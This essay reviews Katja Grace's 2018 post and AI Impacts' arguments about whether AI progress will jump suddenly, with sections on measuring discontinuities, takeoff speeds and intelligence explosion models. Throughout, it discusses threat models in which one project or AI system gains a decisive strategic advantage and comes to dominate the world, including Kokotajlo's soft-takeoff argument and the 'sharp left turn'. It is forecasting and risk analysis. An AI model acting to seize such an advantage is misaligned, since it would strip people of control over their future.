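# Katja Grace's "Will AI see sudden progress?" and the arguments for a discontinuity in AI

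## The 2018 post and its measure of a sudden jump

*Will AI see sudden progress?* is a short post that Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, published on 24 February 2018. It is about whether AI progress will follow its past trend until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, or whether one advance near the end will push it far above that trend. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Much of the thinking about AI risk depends on which of these happens. If ability grows gradually, people get to see weak systems misbehave before strong ones exist, and competitors stay close enough to hold each other in check. A sudden jump could give one group or one AI system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

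In 2008, ten years before the post, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated whether AI progress would be sudden on the blog Overcoming Bias, and neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to rewrite its own algorithms would use each improvement to make the next, so that a single project might quickly overtake the rest of the world. People on both sides came to call this "FOOM". Hanson expected many groups to contribute many modest improvements, trading and copying as they went, with no group getting very far ahead.

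In 2018, Grace complained that hardly anyone was changing anyone else's mind about whether AI progress would be sudden, and that much of the evidence sat in private conversations. So she began to write the arguments down. Her post is fewer than 300 words long and only introduces the page that contains them, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). That page went up a day earlier and lists eleven reasons to expect a jump. Most entries give the argument, the replies to it, and a note on its "status", which usually includes the findings that would make the argument strong. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had the same idea at the same time and wrote a companion essay, "Takeoff speeds".

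The format reflects how AI Impacts works. In Filan's interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), on the podcast AXRP, Grace described breaking large questions about the future of AI into smaller ones until somebody can answer them with data. This approach led the project to investigate whether decent cotton gins existed before Eli Whitney's. Grace gave her background in human ecology and philosophy as one reason why the project leans towards history over machine learning.

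Grace wrote in the post that the world "could be taken over without a step change in anything", though she thought this less likely. She found none of the listed arguments very compelling yet, but she knew that many people who had thought about the matter gave a sudden local takeoff substantial probability, and concluded that she was "probably missing things". The longer page has a similar tone, though its wording varies between copies. The undated copy on AI Impacts' main website opens "We aren't convinced by any of the arguments we've seen", while the wiki copy, marked as last updated on 26 May 2020, opens "We do not know of seemingly compelling arguments". Both then describe the matter as an open question.

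### Counting a jump in years

A discontinuity here means a single advance that puts a measure of progress far above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that the advance delivers at once. For instance, AI Impacts' chart of computer chess ratings shows a discontinuity in 2007 equal to slightly more than five years' progress.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes the practice as of December 2019, gives a worked case. A technology stood at 600 units when someone last measured it, and had been gaining 2 units a year. Five years later a new version reaches 800. The gain is 200 units, which the old trend would have needed 100 years to produce. Five years have really gone by, so:

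(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years.

AI Impacts records any discontinuity of more than ten years and calls it "large" if it is at least a hundred, so this one is barely moderate. Because of the subtraction at the end, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground in a day scores zero, since the technology has only returned to its earlier trend.

The figure of 2 units a year depends on a judgment about the previous trend, which the AI Impacts researchers made by eye, with some rules of thumb. They assumed straight lines or exponential curves unless the data clearly showed something else, and leaned towards exponentials in doubtful cases. They took the average rate between the first and last points of whatever stretch they judged relevant. After one surprising leap they kept the old trend, but after two in a row they switched to a faster one. These choices affect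 the measured size of a discontinuity. If the 600 units in the example had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which is also 2 units in the first year, the old trend would have reached 800 in about 86 years, and the discontinuity would have been 81 years instead of 95.

Sparse or noisy data make the problem worse, since almost any new point will miss a trend line that the data barely support. The researchers therefore also judged each case individually, and called a discontinuity "robust" only if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

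AI Impacts also had to choose what to measure, because it is easy to construct a quantity that jumps. Its example is the number of eight-foot unicorns made of marshmallow, which could rise sharply if one rich person took an interest. Miles per dollar will jump more readily for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and more readily for scooters than for transport as a whole. The claim that jumps are rare applies to natural measures of things that people want and are already trying to improve.

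### Shape, speed and date

Whether progress breaks its trend, how fast it goes, and how soon AGI comes are separate questions, though arguments about AI often confuse them. World economic output over the past ten thousand years roughly fits a single accelerating curve. The Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on that scale, but it can be described without any break in the curve. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it or begins to transform the world, could follow a similar curve and still be over in a few years. Conversely, a hundred-year discontinuity in a field that had barely been moving may be small in absolute terms.

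AGI can arrive sooner in the "slow" scenario than in one where little happens until a final leap. If AI systems well short of AGI already speed up research, progress accelerates early and, for a given difficulty of the problem, AGI arrives earlier.

The terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff have been unhelpful. Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, but even that would feel fast to anyone alive today. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Thomas Larsen calls the two concepts "very unclear" and complains that they let people bring in unstated assumptions, such as that a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier.

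Grace also distinguishes between progress before and after AI becomes good enough to do much of the work of building better AI. Her study of discontinuities is about the period before. She told Filan that a strong intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, would be strange enough that the record of other technologies might be no guide to it. But such an explosion could appear from nothing only if AI's usefulness to AI research had suddenly gone from poor to very good, and the record of other technologies is relevant to whether that earlier jump will happen. Evidence against a discontinuity is therefore compatible with very rapid change later, and mostly bears on how much warning people get.

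### A base rate, then reasons for an exception

AI Impacts first asks how likely a large discontinuity would be at a given point if one knew nothing special about AGI. It called this base rate extremely low, though the evidence in early 2018 was thin. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seemed rare, and the project had verified around five, with an unfinished list of other likely cases. By April 2020, Grace (2020) had reported ten large, robust ones from a search of 37 trends. AI Impacts then considers the eleven arguments for thinking AGI is unlike other technologies, which it found "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

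This arrangement puts the burden of proof on whoever expects the jump, and it is debatable whether it belongs there. The history of ship sizes and bridge spans has no obvious bearing on whether some undiscovered algorithm can do science at human level on modest hardware. It can only show how people tend to arrive at such a technology. When many people work on a valuable problem, somebody usually gets a slightly worse version working first, because most technologies combine many small inventions and still work, if less well, with a few of them missing. The base rate applies to AGI if AGI is like that, but if AGI only works once the last part is in place, the base rate is little guide and the argument depends entirely on the second step.

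The right base rate also depends on where the discontinuity would fall. A technology might well see one somewhere in its history, but the chance that it falls at a particular level of progress, such as near human ability, is much lower, as Grace pointed out to Filan.

AI Impacts excludes first appearances from the count. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. There was no earlier progress to compare this with, so measured in years it was an infinitely large discontinuity. Every quantity that starts at zero and later rises has one such moment. Counting these moments would make discontinuities universal without helping to estimate how often existing trends break, which is the relevant question for AI. AI Impacts separately considers the idea that the first AGI might debut at a high level on something important.

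### Whether a takeover needs a jump

Near the top of the page, AI Impacts says that a decisive strategic advantage "arguably" requires some large discontinuity, as does the scenario in which the outcome depends on a single deployment of a single system. If so, how much effort people should put into planning for either scenario depends on how likely a discontinuity is. AI Impacts' claim is somewhat stronger than the one in Grace's post, which treated takeover without a step change only as the less likely case.

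Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputed the claim in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published on the AI Impacts blog in September 2019. He grants Christiano's version of the gradual picture, a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. But he argues that during the industrial era a lead of thirty years would have been enough to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have been a heavy favourite in a war against the entire world of 1910. No power ever got thirty years ahead. If everything moves ten to a hundred times faster, though, the lead required falls to between three years and about four months, and technology companies have leads that long today.

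The usual objection to the idea that a single project could gain the ability to take over during a gradual takeoff is that it would have to innovate faster than all the others combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secret ideas leads, even if the others combined discover far more. He saw no reason why leaks and spying should speed up tenfold along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance of a single project gaining this ability, given a gradual takeoff, at 30 percent or more.

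Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote "My original argument was wrong" and explained that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, in years and in ideas. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 private ideas, which is a three-year lead. If research speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. A three-year lead now requires 3,000 ideas, as many as a thirty-year lead did before. The leader's own research speeds up too, but if most of what drives it is public, rivals speed up nearly as much. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

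Kokotajlo did not entirely give up the conclusion that one group could dominate through a gradual takeoff. He thought it would probably be enough for a single corporation to be doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major nation could pull ahead and easily win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations have a long record of capturing large ones. The exchange therefore strengthened the claim that AI Impacts had qualified with "arguably", at least for a takeoff spread across many competitors. If a gradual takeoff were concentrated in one or two places, somebody could still dominate without any break in the trend.

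### Reception

The post was received best by people without a settled view. Users of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, later voted on the best writing of 2018. According to the *2018 Review*, 59 voters judged 75 posts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, nominated Grace's. He commented under the forum's copy of *Will AI See Sudden Progress?* that it had "updated" him "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)", and another user seconded him. His starting position matters because a list of arguments with replies can change a newcomer's view a great deal without persuading anyone who already holds one of the arguments for their own reasons.

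Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), a research digest that many people in the field read, began on 9 April, six weeks after the post. In issue 60, from July 2019, Shah mentions the post while discussing an essay on how humans came to learn from one another. According to the essay, evolution "stumbled upon" a combination of individual and social learning that suddenly increased reproductive success. Shah wrote that this "cuts against" Grace and Christiano's arguments. He found the essay's account reasonably compelling and moved towards expecting discontinuities in AI, "but not by much".

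Issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter reports conversations that AI Impacts held with Christiano, Hanson, Shah and the researcher Adam Gleave, all of whom "find discontinuities relatively unlikely". AI Impacts had sought them out because they were optimistic about AI safety, so they are not a representative sample of the field. Gleave thought AI was advancing more through added computation than through fundamental insights, which leaves little room for a single discovery to cause a jump. Hanson still expected intelligence to be a large collection of not very general tools that people would have to find one at a time. Shah's estimate of the risk depended heavily on whether takeoff would be discontinuous. He gave roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. Assuming a discontinuous takeoff, he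 put the chance of doom at 70 percent, though he admitted to being very confused about what such a world would look like.

Shah also expected a jump in the number of tasks at which AI beats people, so the answer depends on the measure used. He thinks a few underlying abilities, such as the ability to absorb culture, let humans learn so many tasks so quickly. Once AI reaches human level on those abilities, the number of tasks should rise abruptly, even if the abilities themselves improved smoothly. He dislikes this measure because it shows little progress until AI is nearly at human level.

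People who firmly expected a sudden jump mostly did not reply to the post. In 2021, Filan told Grace that many people still expected fast progress and that the obvious response was to write a rebuttal. Grace knew of none, though she acknowledged that there was a lot of writing to keep track of. She thought some readers had probably changed their minds somewhat, but she doubted that people's minds had changed much overall.

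## Arguments that intelligence itself improves in a jump

Human beings are the best evidence that intelligence can improve abruptly. Their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, yet only humans have built farms, cities and rockets. A small evolutionary change somewhere near human-level intelligence seems to have made an enormous difference to what humans could do, so AI researchers might find a similar change. AI Impacts calls this argument hominid variation and lists it first among its eleven arguments.

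### Apes, humans and brain size

The brain scaling argument adds the guess that humans pulled ahead because their brains grew. Brain size also correlates with intelligence among people, and fairly small differences in intelligence seem to determine who can come up with a new theory in physics. Skull size doesn't limit computers. If a modest increase in brain size did so much, an AI system might become disproportionately better when its developers add hardware.

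AI Impacts' main reply to both arguments is that evolution selected for animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, not for skills like rocket science. By that standard, humans may not be unusually far ahead of earlier hominids. If someone had bred apes for the things humans are good at, they would probably have produced, along the way, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that did those things somewhat badly. It is also unclear how much of human success comes from individual brains, since language lets a group share what each member discovers.

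A separate reply about hardware is that if adding it is cheap and improves AI so much, developers will not wait until the end to add it, and they will already be using a great deal by the time AI reaches any given level. This has held up well. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. A jump could still come if a discovery suddenly made large amounts of hardware far more useful, but that argument depends on the discovery.

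AI Impacts thought further research could still make both arguments convincing. It would have to show that individual humans are radically better than apes at mental tasks that evolution plausibly selected for, and that this explains human success more than the sharing of innovations does. Firm numbers on how brain size relates to important skills would also help.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) seriously challenges the reply about evolution. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, addressed Christiano's version, which says that evolution can switch quickly from ignoring a skill to rewarding it, whereas AI developers reward usefulness all along, so usefulness should rise smoothly. Ngo gave a 50 percent probability that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent probability that developers will continually pursue all the simple,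 powerful changes to their AI systems.

Culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. Ngo cited work by the biologists Lewis and Laland on how skills spread by copying. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average, and at 95 percent it lasts for about twenty. A slightly better memory could therefore double how long every discovery lasts, and small improvements in AI might have similarly large effects. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can keep might still rise smoothly.

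Ngo also doubted that developers are so much more reliable than evolution. The field neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticised them. If developers overlook a good idea while computation gets cheaper, it may have a much larger effect when somebody tries it. Developers who want useful AI also may not be able to train for usefulness directly. They may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, which would make them more like evolution than Christiano allowed.

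Shah answered in the comments with an example about himself. Suppose he studies physics for years, then takes up abstract algebra because he needs it for general relativity, and learns it quickly thanks to the physics. A graph of his ability would show a jump in algebra but not in physics. It would be odd, though, to say that he had overlooked algebra, since he had not been trying to learn it. Evolution likewise was not selecting for culture, whereas developers do select for usefulness. Shah would expect continuous progress even from developers who searched as clumsily as evolution, provided they kept judging AI systems by how useful they are.

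The disagreement depends on whether a little culture gave an ancestral monkey more offspring. If it did, evolution was selecting for the right thing and still took a very long time to find it, and developers could do the same. Shah doubted that a little culture gave this advantage. His answer addresses the claim that developers overlook things better than it addresses the problem of measurement, because it assumes that developers can select for usefulness itself. Ngo called his own arguments speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

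In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a fuller account of what culture changed. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many domains while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope starts from the fact that what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. If culture saves even one ten-thousandth of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes do. In this account, human brains improved smoothly, and progress sped up sharply because culture began to preserve learning that had been lost with each generation.

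Pope sees no comparable waste in AI. Developers put most of their computation into one large training run, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and then slightly adjusting the design. Each new model does start from scratch, but it uses so much more computation than the one before that reusing the old work would add little.

A weak point in this account is that other animals pass on learning too. Their young imitate them, and monkeys have neurons that fire both when they perform an action and when they watch another animal perform it. If saving a little of each generation's learning were enough, many species should have made rapid progress as humans did. Pope's side can answer that imitation gives each generation the same fixed head start, while human culture keeps growing. But that leaves unexplained how humans got from a fixed head start to a growing culture.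 A very small change might have been enough, just as a virus that would have died out can cause an epidemic if the average number of people infected by each case rises from slightly below one to slightly above it.

Nobody knows whether AI has such a threshold ahead of it. Language models normally lose what they work out in a conversation because it isn't added to their weights, the numbers that store what they learned in training. Developers could still reduce this loss. Pope's argument removes much of the support that human evolution seemed to give to a jump in AI, but it depends on what happened to our ancestors, which is still disputed.

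### One simple algorithm

If intelligence depends on one simple idea, somebody might discover it all at once, and AI would improve in a huge jump because the idea is so valuable. AI Impacts gives several reasons why people suspect there is such an idea. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed to play Go might, with some additions, be enough for a large class of intellectual work. Deep learning might even be the idea already. In that case, only hardware and adjustments are missing, and progress on those would normally be steady, so the argument for a jump is strongest if the idea is still undiscovered.

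AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things and discontinuities are still rare. To change its view, it would need a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, tries to supply the reason. He points to the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units and, he thinks, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a rather small genome. With that same design, people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists, and he thinks nobody has found it yet.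 He does not believe that large language models have it or will ever reach superintelligence.

He concedes that valuable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. Wheels on suitcases are one of his few examples. He therefore relies mainly on the example of the brain.

Byrnes expects "brain-like" AI to look unimpressive for a long time. Once it does anything that resembles general intelligence, he guesses it will take 0 to 30 person-years of further research to turn it into superintelligence. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He also guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system. The transition might take two years or happen within a single training run, even if AI does nothing to improve itself.

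One objection, based on Christiano's line of argument, is that AI developers can use speed, scale and copying to make up for other weaknesses before their systems reach human level, so these advantages should not all arrive at once. Byrnes replies that progress is gradual only if some ingredient improves slowly, and that he cannot think of one that would delay superintelligence without also delaying the first impressive results.

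A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that even if intelligence has a simple core, the algorithms might not come quickly. The history of language models supports this. A few pages can explain how they work, but developers needed years of engineering and vastly more computation to get from the first interesting models to today's. Brain-like AI would probably also go through a period when it worked, but inefficiently. Byrnes thinks language models are a poor guide because they got their early abilities easily, by imitating human text. Brain-like AI would have to develop its abilities from scratch, so most of the effort would come before anybody found it useful. His forecast thus depends on a bad version of the algorithm being nearly useless.

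He kept this view, with some adjustments, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026. He no longer says that language models will "plateau", since even chess engines keep getting better at chess, but he says they struggle more the further a task is from anything people have already done. He admitted that, if pressed for a guess beforehand, he would have underestimated them. Their progress makes it more likely that language models, or something built on them, will get to AGI first, though it does not refute his argument from the cortex.

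### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Some people told AI Impacts that it was a discontinuity, at least in how well one system could play several games. If it was, AI may be prone to discontinuities.

AI Impacts had not investigated whether the claim was true. It also left open whether anyone had put much effort into playing many games with one system. If nobody had, a jump would mean little. Even a real discontinuity would be in only one of many AI trends, and would give no reason to expect another at any particular point, such as near AGI.

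AI Impacts said it would change its mind if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity, and people had been working on the relevant measure beforehand. It would then expect more discontinuities around AGI, and would raise its estimate by more than the new base rate alone required. The finding would also suggest that the many people who expect a jump have good reasons, even if nobody has put them into a good argument.

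Byrnes argues that it took a lot of work to get a program like AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human. This shows that human level need not be a natural stopping place, but it does not show a discontinuity, which depends on how a new system compares with the best earlier ones. Chess programs were already far better than people when AlphaZero learned the game.

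### When AI does the research

The intelligence explosion is the best known of the five arguments. People use their intelligence to improve many things, but they have done little to improve the human brain. AI could improve its own design, and each improvement would make the next one easier. AI Impacts notes that this is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might look much like one from the outside.

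Grace replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate the world. She would take the argument more seriously if someone found a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models of the relevant variables pointed to very fast growth.

A simple model shows what such a loop requires. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far produces *r* doublings of AI capability, and that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its capability. To double capability again, AI has to do 2^(1/r) times as much research as it did for the previous doubling. But it now works twice as fast, so the time needed changes by a factor of

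2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

The values of *r* below are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.71 times the previous one | 3.3 years |
| 1 | the same as the previous one | 10 years |
| 0.5 | twice the previous one | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. Every row contains the same feedback loop, but progress accelerates only when *r* is above 1, which is AI Impacts' point about loops that fizzle out. Even in the top row, no single step departs from the curve.

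Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2. In the simple model, each doubling at 1.2 takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take a little over six years. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and the loop soon stalls.

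The model also assumes that research needs only intelligence. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, have stressed that AI research also needs chips to run experiments, and that a shortage of chips could delay it. Suppose that AI researchers who are twice as capable get only 41 percent more done, because they spend much of their time waiting for results. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.26 times as long as the last, and the explosion does not happen. Better researchers might reduce the delay by designing experiments that need less computing power, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

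MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for rapid change depends less on software improving itself. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. Once the two are similar in size, total research effort will grow at closer to the AI rate, which they think could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. They expect a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in mathematics and computer science. Pope, who rejects the analogy with evolution, also accepts that progress could accelerate sharply around the time when AI contributes more to AI research than people do.

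What these estimates mean for Grace's question depends on a distinction between two ideas that people often treat as one under the name "hard takeoff". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, drew this distinction in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). In a "sudden emergence", AI systems matter little until a jump produces extremely capable ones. The wiki page *Sudden emergence* describes this as a discontinuity to AGI, rather than from it. An "explosive aftermath" is very rapid change once AGI exists, and either could happen without the other.

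The estimates of *r* concern what happens once AI does the research. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, but the simple model starts with such AI already in existence, so it cannot show whether that AI will arrive suddenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on a sudden arrival either, since the work done by AI could overtake the work done by people without any break in its trend. If AI becomes a large help to AI researchers well before it can replace them, there is less room for a jump from useless to fully capable. But Byrnes expects the jump to come from a kind of AI that hardly anybody uses yet, so early help from today's AI would not reassure him.

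## Arguments that the first capable systems arrive far ahead of what came before

Under the other six arguments, AI could improve steadily but its effects would arrive all at once. Most replies rely on the tendency for a slightly worse version of a technology to come first, which Christiano applied to AI in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Somebody will probably build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one, and it would already change the world almost as much.

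Yudkowsky offered start-ups as a counterexample, since small companies sometimes succeed where large ones have failed. Christiano answered that a very small share of technological progress comes from start-ups that advance rapidly and unpredictably towards a particular technical goal. Each of the six arguments is a reason why the slightly worse AGI might not come first, or might not matter much if it did.

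### Many copies at once

Once a company has built one AGI, it can run many copies with little extra effort, so the total amount of machine intelligence in the world might rise abruptly. AI Impacts calls this argument deployment scaling. According to a related argument, train versus test, the company would already have the hardware to run those copies. Searching for a good design probably takes far more computation than training a system of that design, which takes far more than running one copy. If training takes as much computation as running one copy for 100,000 years, a company that finishes the training in three months has enough chips to run 400,000 copies at once.

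AI Impacts replies that copying software can amplify a jump in progress, but that it is hard to see how it could create one. A company that writes a better audio player can copy it to millions of computers, but nearly all of them already have a player that is only slightly worse. All software is easy to copy, so if this caused discontinuities, they would be everywhere. Human-level AGI software would have spread quickly in 2018 because it would have been so much better than anything else then running on the same hardware, but its invention would already have been a discontinuity.

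AI companies now release models much as this reply describes. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, as an upgrade to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists better coding and reasoning, a lower price and up to 30 percent faster output. The new copies mostly do work that copies of an older model were already doing.

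The reply fails if the older model could not do the work at all, because hundreds of thousands of copies of the new model would then be hundreds of thousands of new workers. But in that case the jump comes from whatever made the new model able to do the work. AI Impacts thought it was more likely to have missed a stronger version of the "train versus test" argument than of the "deployment scaling" argument.

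### The first of a new kind

AGI might be the first of its kind and begin at a high level on something that matters, which AI Impacts calls "starting high". The first aeroplane, for example, did not fly far, fast or high, but it was already 40 feet wide, and no earlier flying machines were only slightly larger than an albatross. The low base rate of discontinuities leaves out first appearances, so it would not apply to such a case.

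AI Impacts replies that if the new ability were important, some older and broader measure would jump too. An AGI with a new trait that could revolutionise the economy would also be suddenly better at turning resources into profit, which people have been trying to do for a very long time. Aeroplane width, by contrast, could start high because nobody cared about it.

This reply shows that an important high start for AGI would be an ordinary discontinuity in an older measure, so the base rate applies to it. AGI could still start high. The strength of the reply depends on how good the search for past discontinuities was, and AI Impacts admits that it may not have looked properly at how unusual technologies affect very broad measures.

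Some people also believe that a poor version of AGI could not work at all. AI Impacts offers humans as a counterexample. If an ideal AGI would be much cleverer than a person, then people are already a working but lesser general intelligence.

According to the uneven skills argument, a machine must be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace the person doing it. By the time its worst skill is good enough, its others may be far better than any human's. For example, self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere, so cyclists might suddenly become safer when such cars become common.

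AI Impacts replies that if this argument held, large discontinuities would be common, because one kind of process often replaces another, but they are rare. People can also use parts of a new process before it completely replaces the old one. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will not cause a jump in navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that this does not work for every skill. If a computer reacts very fast but cannot drive safely, a human driver cannot make use of its speed.

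That exception could matter a great deal for research. If an AI works a hundred times as fast as a scientist but makes a serious mistake every few pages, a person has to check everything, and the work goes only as fast as the checking. Once mistakes are rare enough that no one needs to check, the work speeds up enormously, although the AI itself is no faster. Of the six arguments, the one from uneven skills is the least weakened by its reply, at least for work where checking takes up most of the time.

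### When a little more is worth a lot more

Steady progress in AI could produce a jump in economic value, or in the ability to take over the world. Boats, for example, may improve steadily for years but be no use for trade until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts calls this the payoff thresholds argument, and replies that value is actually the less likely thing to jump.

Its example is a gun that becomes 100 times as useful if its bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres per second, when bullets from existing guns travel at only 100. Suppose an ordinary gun is worth $100 and the fast one $10,000. Somebody will make the fast gun as soon as it costs $9,900 to make, because buyers will pay that much, rather than wait until it costs $200. The buyer then has a far better gun but is only slightly better off, and most of the benefit comes later as the price falls. But bullet speed has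 risen fivefold in one step. If it had been rising by 2 metres per second a year, the new gun represents about 200 years of progress.

The example implies that technical measures will jump while value grows more smoothly. AI Impacts offered this as theory. Nuclear weapons are one case that seems to fit, but AI Impacts did not know how well other evidence supports it.

This works only if manufacturers know roughly where the threshold is, have enough money to reach it early, and money is what limits their progress. AI companies are willing to spend before they are paid. OpenAI, for example, has run at a large loss for years. But nobody knows exactly how good an AI must be to do a researcher's whole job, so companies cannot tell how much to spend on the last improvement. If the missing part is an idea, more money may not help them find it sooner.

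The reply also depends on competition, because a manufacturer with no rivals could wait until the fast gun cost $200 to make and then collect nearly all of the gain at once. The reply is weakest for the ability to take over the world. No customer pays for that ability, so spending on it doesn't rise to match its value. A company could reach that threshold while trying to develop a better office assistant to sell.

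Robots fit the gun example fairly well. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Yet they compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Robots gained these abilities long before most of their value, which seems likely to arrive slowly.

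### Overtaking people

The human-competition threshold is a version of the payoff argument specific to AI. People do most of the world's valuable work. An AI slightly worse than people at this work might earn little, while one slightly better could take over much of it at once.

AI Impacts replies that there is no single human level to overtake, because people vary widely in skill and a machine's advantage over any one person varies from task to task. An AI can therefore start by doing some tasks better than some people. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if the range of human skill turned out to be very narrow on some ability that matters almost everywhere.

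*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about this from 240 projects, collected mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

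The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in an update. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates that update to July 2026 and reports the score as 16.1 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

This is very fast, but it is not a discontinuity by Grace's definition. The rate rose 13.3 points in the roughly nine months from October to July. At that pace, the next 25.5 points would have taken about 17 months. They took four, so Fable 5.2 was roughly 13 months ahead of a straight-line trend. On an exponential trend, it was less than a month ahead. Both figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

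However, the index could hardly have shown a discontinuity that large, because scores stop at 100 percent and even a perfect score in November would have been less than five years ahead of the straight line. The result shows that AI can move quickly through part of the human range without a discontinuity, but it doesn't rule one out on a broader measure.

The automation rate also makes progress look more abrupt than it is, because each project passes or fails as a whole. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent must get every one right. If it gets each part right 69 percent of the time, it completes about 2.4 percent of projects. Raising its success rate on each part to 91.5 percent raises the share of projects it completes to about 41 percent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked judges which of two agents had come closer to finishing a project. By this measure, newer models were generally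 better than older ones, although they all failed almost every project.

Some of the rise between October and July came from better testing conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents up to 24 hours per project, more professional software and a second agent to criticise their work. It also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. That limit is close to the $200 median cost of having a person do the project, so value improved less than ability.

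The detailed results support Grace's reply that the comparison with people depends on the task. In the July update, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Results also vary between benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the model's gain on the Remote Labor Index "large and important" but notes that the model barely improved on Claude Opus 5.5 in some other tests.

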